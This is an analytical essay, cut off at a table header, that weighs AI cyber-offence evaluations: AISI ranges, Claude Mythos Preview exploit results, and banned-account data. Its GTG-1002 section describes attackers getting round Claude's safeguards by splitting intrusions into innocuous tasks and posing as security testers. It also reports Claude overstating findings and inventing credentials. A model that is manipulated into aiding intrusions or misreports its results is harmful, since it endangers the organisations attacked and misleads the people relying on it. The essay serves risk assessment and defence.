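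The consistency matters at least as much as the speed. After 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve this particular range at least 78% of the time. The $168 cost is also very low by the standards of the cost survey, since it would pay a Google expert for about 40 minutes.

AISI gave the models an objective and no hints about how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about how the protected systems worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this kind of original research on its earlier ranges. Some of this work was weaponization, but the Astra models did it partway through the intrusion, after they had encountered the protected systems.

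Their success also makes Sol's failure more informative. Until a model solved Zero Energy, the range might have been impossible to solve. Now it is clear that there was a way in and that Sol did not find it. But because AISI did not plant a route, there is no fixed list of steps to count, so it is harder to tell how close Sol came. This design makes the range more realistic but makes it harder for AISI to locate a bottleneck.

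The results also bear on OpenAI's end-to-end route to Critical, which its own published evidence on Astra did not address.

### How far the simulation resembles a real company

AISI tested the models with their safeguards turned off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that the institute had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter protections. This point is fair for now, but it will matter less once open-weight models catch up, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

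The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI acknowledges is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards.

A real company has far more computers to explore, which makes an attack harder than in the test, but it also has forgotten servers and employees who reuse passwords, which make it easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems reasonable if those companies have nobody watching for intruders.

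Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The error, in the range's router, let the models skip the work of breaking into the outward-facing computers first, though they still had no login credentials. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise", meaning that an intruder is already inside.

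This means that no model has got into a company from outside in any of the three ranges, and none of the ranges has an equivalent of the thieves' delivery stage. The results are still an achievement, because the models had to defeat the protections around the internal systems. AISI plans to address the missing stage in the next version of Zero Energy by testing models from one position outside the network and another inside it.

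The ranges also leave out some of the work at the start and end of an attack. AISI chooses the victim and the objective, so the model does not have to decide which company is worth attacking. Zero Energy ends when the model controls the research computers, but at that point the bridge thieves would still have to recognise the real bid.

AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is true of the models' ability to attack this network from this starting point, because they could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software, a human guide or internet access, which AISI had switched off. But they might succeed less often than these results suggest against a company that actively defends its network.

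### Staying undetected

The largest gap concerns stealth. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and no defensive software. Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but it has no security operations centre (a team that watches a network for intruders), and neither people nor AI systems respond to an attack. Haigh says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations centre.

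Speed would matter more if the range had defenders. On an undefended range, a faster model only saves time and money. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour of an attack. An attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would then go undetected about 11% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 76% for its fastest. The faster model could therefore be at least four times as likely to go undetected. This advantage would shrink if its activity were also easier to detect, which the published times don't measure.

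Google's key skills benchmark does test stealth, and Irregular has separate evasion challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, in a set covering evasion, network attacks, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This suggests that Astra has some skill at hiding. But staying hidden during one short task is much easier than staying hidden through 15 hours of experiments on somebody else's network, where a single careless step can expose the intruder. Testing any skill separately has weaknesses, and they are probably worse for stealth, because an attacker needs it at every other stage.

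AISI has tested models against working detection systems at least once. Its engineers ran several leading models against a staging copy of its own research platform, which AISI says had exactly the same defences as the live version. All of the models found problems worth fixing. But the exercise was meant to find configuration mistakes, so it was closer to a security audit than to a contest between an intruder and a defender.

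In April 2026, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, protection on individual machines, and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has the machine protection but not the incident response. To measure whether a model can stay hidden, AISI would have to let defenders isolate computers and cancel stolen passwords during the attack, then record how often the model still reached its goal. A simpler test that ended the run after a set number of alerts would still penalize careless actions.

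## Claude Mythos Preview and the cost of finding vulnerabilities

In 2026, AI models became good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, one of the most expensive parts of an attack. That makes the year a fair test of what happens when AI relieves a single bottleneck. The models found thousands of flaws, and the people who check and fix them fell far behind. It is much less clear whether attacks became cheaper, because nearly all the figures come from people using the models to defend software.

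Most of the evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected partners. It was the first model to finish AISI's simulated corporate network.

### Why this work was expensive

The easy-to-find flaws in important software are mostly gone. Programmers have reread the code for years and tested it with fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the remaining flaws are, almost by definition, hard to find.

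An attacker who finds a flaw still has to build an exploit for it. Operating systems and browsers have several layers of protection, so one flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading a piece of memory, and the attacker has to combine several flaws to take over the machine. Security testers told Anthropic that they would have needed weeks to write exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in hours. Much of this work is part of weaponization, which took about 36% of an average attack's resources in Google DeepMind's cost survey.

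### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's researchers gave the model the source code of well-known programs, asked it to find vulnerabilities, and ran many copies at once. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash machines remotely.

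The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so $20,000 is a better estimate of what the search cost. At the $2,000 a day that Google's survey assumed, $20,000 would pay an expert for ten days, which is very little time to search an operating system that other experts have been checking for decades. However, the $20,000 seems to cover only the cost of running the model, and not the cost of employing the people who set up the search and checked the results.

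Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, each model made 250 attempts to turn 50 known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The article adds that Anthropic ran the test itself, supplied the flaws, and removed the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser. A real attacker would also have to find a flaw and escape the sandbox.

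In another test, the models looked for ways to crash about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, a little more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 never did. Opus 4.6 was already fairly good at finding flaws, so the bigger improvement was in exploiting them.

Even so, Mythos Preview often failed to exploit what it found. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because the kernel's other defences stopped it. It did combine flaws to give an ordinary Linux user complete control of the machine, but this helps only an attacker who already has an account there.

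The model found a more serious flaw, 17 years old, in FreeBSD, another operating system. With no human help after the first request, it built an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of an affected server. An attack like this doesn't require anyone to open an email.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit of this general kind overnight and had a working one by morning. This is an anecdote, and the engineers build AI systems professionally, but it is the sort of uplift we would expect if the cost collapse argument is right.

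### How many of the flaws were real?

By late May, about 50 partner organisations had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on the programme that gave them access. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

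Anthropic itself had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scans found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, and the model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were high or critical.

A success rate above 90% is impressive for an automated search, but nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, and Anthropic used that sample to suggest that thousands of severe flaws were waiting for review. The larger sample supports a smaller estimate of nearly 3,900 severe flaws in the open-source projects.

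Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the figures suspicious because almost none of the flaws had been patched and Anthropic was asking readers to trust it about the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, and it publishes a digital fingerprint of each report so that anyone can later confirm the report existed on the date claimed. But the fingerprint doesn't show how serious the flaw is. Until the details come out, outsiders have to rely on people who have used the model on their own software.

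### XBOW, Cloudflare and curl

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, tried Mythos Preview on websites with known vulnerabilities. A model got credit for a vulnerability only if it demonstrated a working exploit. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the site's source code. At 42% fewer, Mythos Preview would miss 29 vulnerabilities if Opus 4.6 missed 50.

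XBOW found that Mythos Preview was better at spotting possible flaws than at proving that they mattered, and that it overstated the practical importance of its findings. XBOW could often get better results for the same money by running a cheaper model for longer.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects websites, used Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found many of the same bugs but stopped before combining them into a working attack. Mythos Preview could complete the attack by combining several minor flaws into a serious one.

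Mythos Preview needed a lot of help to find vulnerabilities across a large codebase. Cloudflare estimates that a single session on a project of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of it. The company therefore built a system that divided the search into many narrow tasks, had a separate AI agent try to disprove each finding, and checked whether an outsider could reach the flaw. Cloudflare considers this last check the most important because a bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach it.

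The least enthusiastic account is *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and games consoles worldwide. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team rejected three as false alarms, classed a fourth as an ordinary bug, and accepted one, of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing.

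### How the accounts fit together

These results conflict less than they seem to. Over the previous eight to ten months, Stenberg's team had fixed two to three hundred bugs found by other AI tools, including perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities. Anthropic was mostly scanning projects that had not been through this process. Even a model that is excellent at finding flaws will find few in code that has just been fixed with the help of similar models.

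The gap between curl and the other projects is also smaller than it appears from the headlines. Anthropic's 23,019 candidates in more than 1,000 projects average at most 23 per project, with about six rated high or critical. In curl, the model flagged five vulnerabilities and about twenty other bugs. That is below average, which is roughly what one would expect for an unusually careful project.

But curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Researchers found them in a rush of attention after the Mythos scan, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). AISLE (2026) says it found six of the 18, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, and credits researchers using Anthropic's models with one. AISLE sells a rival AI scanner, so it has an interest in this comparison. Still, the 25-year-old flaw was already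 in the code in May, and the Mythos scan missed it.

Chance probably explains some of the miss. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings varied by as much as 30% between runs, but on a list of five that is only one or two findings. The difference between one confirmed flaw and 18 is more likely due to how many people looked, how many tools they used, and how long they spent. One scan of a large project is weak evidence of what a determined group could find in it.

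People also mean different things by a "real" vulnerability. In November, an Anthropic scanning service, whose underlying model the company did not name, sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So 91% of the reports identified something worth fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised. Anthropic's own success rate, by contrast, counts a flaw as real even if the project's developers consider it outside the threats they defend against.

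Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits came from a very different task than XBOW's, so they don't necessarily contradict XBOW's finding that the model was weaker at proving flaws. In the Firefox test, the model already had the flaw and could experiment on the program directly. Whether somebody can exploit a live website may depend on how its owner has configured it, which the model can't learn from reading the code.

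### From finding flaws to fixing them

Anthropic says that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch them. The company keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) had updated them by November:

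| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and developers fixed about three flaws a day. The proportion fixed doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unfixed tripled, to almost 4,500. The count of fixes may be too low, because developers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. VulnCheck (2026), a security company, examined Anthropic's records about five months after the launch and found only 202 fixes, which suggests that fixing sped up in the autumn. It also found 245 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn.

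Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That seems inconsistent with its count of 75 fixes among 530 serious flaws reported. The average probably covers only flaws that developers had already fixed. It could therefore leave out all the slow fixes, because so little time had passed since the launch.

The backlog of findings that have not yet reached developers is even longer. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. In April, Anthropic planned to have a person check every finding before reporting it, to avoid flooding developers. But by November, it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases at the developers' request. Skipping the check speeds up reporting but leaves developers to verify the findings themselves.

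Many maintainers are volunteers or work in very small teams. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and spending almost all his working time on them. AI had improved the reports, which made them harder to dismiss. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that it could rest.

AI can also write patches, but these need checking too. Cloudflare let the model write some and found that a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else. Stenberg found some of the suggested patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

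Companies that pay people to fix their own code have patched vulnerabilities much faster. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. So the new bottleneck is worst for open-source projects, whose code many companies use without paying anyone to maintain it.

A patch protects nobody until people install it. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts, Stenberg (2026) recalls a large American power company that found an outdated copy of curl's code on a Windows computer and asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another program had installed the file and only that program's makers could safely replace it. The company first had to find out which program had installed the file.

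### What changed for attackers

An attacker using the same model can skip most of this queue, because he needs only one flaw that works against his chosen target and can test it by trying it. He doesn't have to sort through 37,966 candidates or write reports to volunteers.

An attacker may not need a new flaw, since a published patch shows where the old one was. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview chose 40 known Linux vulnerabilities that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues write that each exploit would historically have taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

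Suppose a company installs patches 30 days after their release and attackers need 14 days to build an exploit. The company is exposed for 16 days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, and the company would have to install patches within 17 days to bring it back to 16.

Some security teams now aim to install patches within two hours, according to Cloudflare. The company doubts this can work, because testing a patch properly may take a day, and an untested patch can do more damage than the flaw. It recommends designing systems so that a flaw in one part does not give an intruder access to the rest. Cloudflare sells products that do this, and XBOW, which concluded that testing live websites is the hard part, sells those tests. Both companies may be right, but they have a commercial interest in these views. The claim that attackers will speed up is still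 a forecast.

The figures from Anthropic, its partners and curl show that models can find flaws and build exploits cheaply, and that many fixes are late, but none of them counts attacks. Showing that attacks have become cheaper or more frequent would require evidence of more break-ins through software flaws, or of a shorter gap between a flaw's publication and its first use against a victim. Either trend would also have to be distinguishable from changes that began before these models existed.

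### Is one stage enough for a threshold?

The case for setting a threshold at this stage alone is that attackers could do damage faster than flaws can be fixed. If a developer waited for break-ins to rise before restricting a model, thousands of known flaws would still be unfixed by then. Finding a flaw that gives direct access to a server, as in FreeBSD, also gets an attacker through several stages at once.

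However, an exploit alone does not complete an attack, since the bridge thieves would still have to recognise the bid. Restricting one model may also achieve little if attackers can run a cheaper one for longer, as XBOW's results suggest. Defenders can use the model too, including before their software goes on sale.

Anthropic argues that the skills that make these models dangerous also make them invaluable for fixing software, and it expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. Carlini and colleagues compare the models to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but are now a routine part of defence. The comparison is encouraging for a company like Mozilla, which can fix its own browser and send the update to its users. XBOW found that the model did better when it could read the source code, so companies that keep their code private have a further advantage. Open-source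 projects don't, because attackers can read their code too.

On balance, the exploit results, rather than the number of flaws found, justify a threshold. Opus 4.6 could already find plenty of flaws, and anyone could use it. Mythos Preview added the ability to turn flaws in well-protected software into working attacks, sometimes for people who could not have done so themselves. A developer has good reason to put safeguards around that ability before knowing how well the model handles the other stages. It also can't rely on the model's refusals alone. Cloudflare's copy, which lacked the usual extra safeguards, sometimes refused legitimate security work and then accepted the same work after an irrelevant change to the project's setup.

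The objections bear more on what the safeguards should be. Anthropic chose to let defenders use the model first. This head start helps only to the extent that people fix flaws during it. Seven months after the launch, they had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. A developer who judged the head start by the number of flaws found would overestimate how ready the defenders were.

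## Where recorded attackers use AI

Companies that run AI models can see some of what attackers ask the models to do, so their records can be used to test the stage model against real misuse. In a large set of records that Anthropic published, two thirds of the attackers used AI to write malware, and about one in fifteen used it for lateral movement (moving around inside a breached network). That seems to fit the finding in Google's cost survey that preparation is expensive. But the number of methods an attacker used AI for was a poor indicator of how dangerous the attacker was. In the most detailed case, the AI also linked the stages together, which a count of stages cannot measure.

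### The 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They identified the attack methods in a summary of each user's activity and matched them to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

The researchers kept only the accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to map. Someone who tried many things over several weeks probably left more detail than someone who asked for one program, so the sample may overrepresent busy attackers even compared with all the accounts Anthropic banned.

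| What the attackers used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---:|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, removing data and damaging systems together made up only 8.7% of the observations. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use AI in the early stages.

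That may be right, but an attacker can use AI inside a network only after getting in. If only 80 of the 832 did, the 54 who used AI for lateral movement would be about two thirds of them, the same share as used it to write malware. Anthropic also bans the attackers it catches, so some may have lost access before they reached the later stages. 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which people naturally use to write programs.

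Early and late stages are also hard to separate. More than half of the accounts used AI to collect data from a computer, which normally happens after a break-in. Many of these attackers were probably writing programs that would collect data later. ATT&CK classifies the technique by its purpose, but in the seven-stage chain, using a model to write such a program counts as weaponization.

Between the first and second halves of the year, attackers' use of AI for account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist in a breached network) rose 8.9%, while their use of it for phishing fell 8.6%. In *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers are applying AI deeper in the attack. If these are relative changes, though, they are small, with about 109 uses of account discovery in the second half for every 100 in the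 first. Guru and colleagues also found that AI use in the late stages stayed light all year.

### How Anthropic scored the danger

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat the attacker poses, including clear intent and technical skill. Another 35 are for how much the model could help with the request and how easily the attacker's way of using it allows automation. The last 30 are for actual or potential consequences.

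Guru and colleagues add the points because they wanted a high score for someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. Risk formulas usually multiply their factors, as Murray and colleagues' formula for expected harm does, so a zero for any factor makes the result zero. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's help and none for consequences scores 60 by addition and 0 by multiplication. Addition is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first. But the scores can't serve as estimates of harm because, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, they don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

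The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If many accounts had scored just below the medium-risk cut-off, a small increase in their scores could also have produced a large jump in the share. The percentages don't establish that the number of dangerous attackers grew, since they cover only the accounts Anthropic caught and could map.

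Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which gives points for consequences, because an attacker already inside a victim's network has usually done more damage than one still writing malware.

### Breadth and danger

The number of techniques an attacker uses is a weak indicator of how dangerous they are. Anthropic found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk scores.

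This is less surprising given how an attacker accumulates techniques. One of the bridge thieves might ask a model for a program that hides itself, survives a restart, steals passwords and sends them to him. He would have at least four techniques in an afternoon, but he may never get the program onto Ruth's computer. Another thief might use only two techniques, logging in with a stolen password and copying the bid.

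The measure of skill also has a weakness. Claude graded skill from the attackers' prompts and use of tools, which may make it hard to tell how much an attacker knows when the model does most of the work.

Broad use of AI is a problem for anyone who judges danger by counting the stages in which attackers use it. It is less of a problem for bottleneck analysis, because help with one stage that takes a lot of resources can matter more than help with five that take few. Both approaches look at stages one at a time, but GTG-1002, the only attacker in the study whose score of 100 Guru and colleagues discuss, was dangerous mainly because of how it joined them together.

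### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group it believes is Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

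The group built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security companies and were testing defences. The division of labour was roughly this:

| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and deceived Claude about the purpose |
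| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Lateral movement | Collected login credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
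| Documentation | Kept records of the whole operation | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes.

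If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team can in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions. This is mostly what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. But Anthropic estimated that share from the volume, speed and pattern of activity, which don't show how much each contribution mattered. People chose the victims and decided when to attack and what to steal. The estimate also doesn't appear to include the work of building the software that ran Claude.

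The campaign fits the cost survey less well than the malware figures do. Weaponization was the most expensive stage in the survey, but GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available security tools and developed little malware of its own. Claude wrote exploits, which is part of weaponization, but it also did a great deal of work inside the victims' networks, including sorting stolen data by value, which was the scarce skill in the bridge case. A developer who tested models only on the survey's two most expensive stages would have missed much of what made Claude useful in this campaign.

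### Claude's errors and the missing evidence

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic does not estimate how long the checking took, but it could easily have been the slowest part of the human work. If Claude reported 20 important discoveries and a person needed 15 minutes to check each one, the checking would take five hours, far longer than the few minutes of approval in Anthropic's examples. Open-source developers have a similar problem with the flaws that AI models report to them.

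Attackers can automate some of the checking, however. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose system retested each reported way into a network before adding it to the results. Judging whether a stolen document matters is harder to automate than checking whether a password works, so people may have to keep doing it for longer.

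Critics of the GTG-1002 report objected that it included no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help defenders recognise an intruder. Without them, other security teams could not search their own records for the same group, and outsiders had little way to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic did notify the authorities and share information with affected organisations. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several newer cases, which partly answers the objection for those cases, but the GTG-1002 case is no easier to verify.

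MITRE has added the campaign to ATT&CK, but its entry is based on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation. The entry also describes the attackers more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus".

Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it used the same report to argue that models like Claude are crucial for defence. But a company has little reason to advertise that attackers used its product to break into government agencies, so there is good reason to believe the campaign happened. The 80 to 90% estimate deserves more caution, because Anthropic alone has published an estimate and holds the full records behind it.

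### Does ATT&CK miss the orchestration?

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques under 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts in Anthropic's study had comparable counts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues argue that GTG-1002 differed in its orchestration, because an AI agent carried out successive steps and decided itself what to try next. ATT&CK had no entry for this kind of orchestration at the time of the study.

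In the bridge theft, for example, the list of techniques might be exactly the same if one thief with an AI agent did in a night what eight thieves would do in a month. Someone reading the list couldn't tell that the crime had become so much easier.

Even the list of techniques depends on who compiles it. MITRE's page on GTG-1002 has 26 entries, while Anthropic counted 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues name two techniques for lateral movement, which means reaching other machines inside a network. Neither is among MITRE's 26 entries, although its description of the campaign mentions lateral movement. An analyst who used MITRE's list could therefore miss lateral movement, the strongest marker of a dangerous attacker in Anthropic's study. One of the entries covers obtaining an AI tool, but the orchestration appears only in the description.

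Whether this omission is a fault in ATT&CK is debatable. ATT&CK is meant to record what attackers do, and a stolen password opens the same account whether a person or an agent types it. A defender can also detect some of the orchestration by its speed, since GTG-1002 sustained several operations per second at its peak. The omission matters more to a developer setting a capability threshold. Orchestration largely determines how many attacks a small group can run, and a developer who used ATT&CK as a checklist would have no reason to test for it.

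Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span the existing ones and describe how an agent combines techniques. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was discussing changes with MITRE.

Guru and colleagues used the previous version of MITRE's catalogue, in which defence evasion was the largest category. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release divided defence evasion into two tactics, stealth and defence impairment. Repeating the study now would split that category in two even if attackers had not changed their behaviour.

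The October release went further towards what Anthropic wanted. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a new entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The change is probably modest, though. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks grew from 222 techniques to 227, and some of the additions may not concern AI. It kept the same 15 tactics. Guru and colleagues want a way to describe how techniques fit together, which adding techniques to the list does not provide.

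MITRE (2026) also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue separate from ATT&CK that covers attacks on AI systems, such as tricking a company's chatbot with hidden instructions. GTG-1002's deception of Claude is an attack of this kind, while the intrusions that followed belong in ATT&CK.

### AI at every stage

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes attackers who used AI through most or all of an attack. Anthropic says cyber operations were once limited by the supply of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them. The new cases suggest that AI can help with both.

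One group, GTG-20006, matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, which is associated with Russian espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI for reconnaissance, phishing, breaking in, keeping access and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it escaped detection.

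Hutchins and colleagues saw an advantage for defenders that depended partly on intruders having to reuse their tools, but GTG-20006 seems to have been able to rebuild its tools with little effort. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, although it adds that capable attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". It doesn't report how often the rebuilt malware worked, or for how long.

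Other cases involve less experienced people. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran a research programme that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. One had interned at a security company, so they were not complete beginners. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude against political parties, media organisations and the companies that supply their software. He broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform.

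Such cases show that small groups can do a lot with AI, and Anthropic concludes from them that attackers no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks. But the cases don't show how much the AI helped, because no one knows what these people would have managed without it. A talented student with a month to spare might have found some of those flaws without AI.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, show how an attack can skip a resource-intensive stage. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials. In one, they went from a single stolen token (a digital pass that lets software log in) to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, without needing a zero-day.

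Anthropic chose these cases because they were novel and notable, and says they are not typical misuse. They are therefore consistent with the earlier finding that late-stage use was rare, and they can't show that ordinary attackers have caught up. The cases show what is possible, and the 832 accounts show what was common among the attackers Anthropic caught, but neither source shows how common any use of AI is among attackers in general.

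### When use points to a bottleneck

Banned accounts are a poor sample of attackers. They exclude attackers who do not use AI, those the company never caught, and those who run open-weight models on their own computers. The most careful attackers are probably the most likely to be missing.

Each company sees only the use of its own models, as Anthropic acknowledges, but attackers can combine models from different companies. The French activist, for example, used several models to check one another's findings. If an attacker wrote malware with Claude and planned the intrusion with another company's model, Anthropic's records would show only the malware. Google's records of Gemini misuse, like Anthropic's, suggest a move towards using AI in live operations during 2025. This agreement makes a wider trend more plausible, but the two companies' figures cannot be added together because the same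 group could appear in both.

One group can spread its work over several accounts, as GTG-1002 did, so an account that looks harmless may belong to a dangerous operation. Some attackers also use stolen access keys, which makes their activity appear to come from the keys' owners.

Even perfect records of how attackers use AI would not show which stages are bottlenecks. Some of the use may be for tasks that were already easy, as with the 12,000 recorded attempts behind Google's cost survey. A stage where nobody uses AI could still be a severe bottleneck that models are not yet good enough to relieve.

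To show that AI had relieved a bottleneck, a company would need to know how attackers fared at that stage without AI. It could compare how long a group took to replace detected malware before and after the group started using AI, or check how many similar groups without AI gave up at that stage. GTG-20006 is probably the closest case, because defenders already knew that detection forced attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools. But Anthropic has published no figures on how long rebuilding took with and without AI.

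## Whether stage-level gains can be combined into one threshold

A developer with good figures for every stage would still need a rule for turning them into one decision. The cases so far use four different rules. Few of the organisations state their rule, so the rules in this table are partly inferred from what the organisations measure and how they act.

| Rule | Where it appears | What it estimates |
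|---|---|---|
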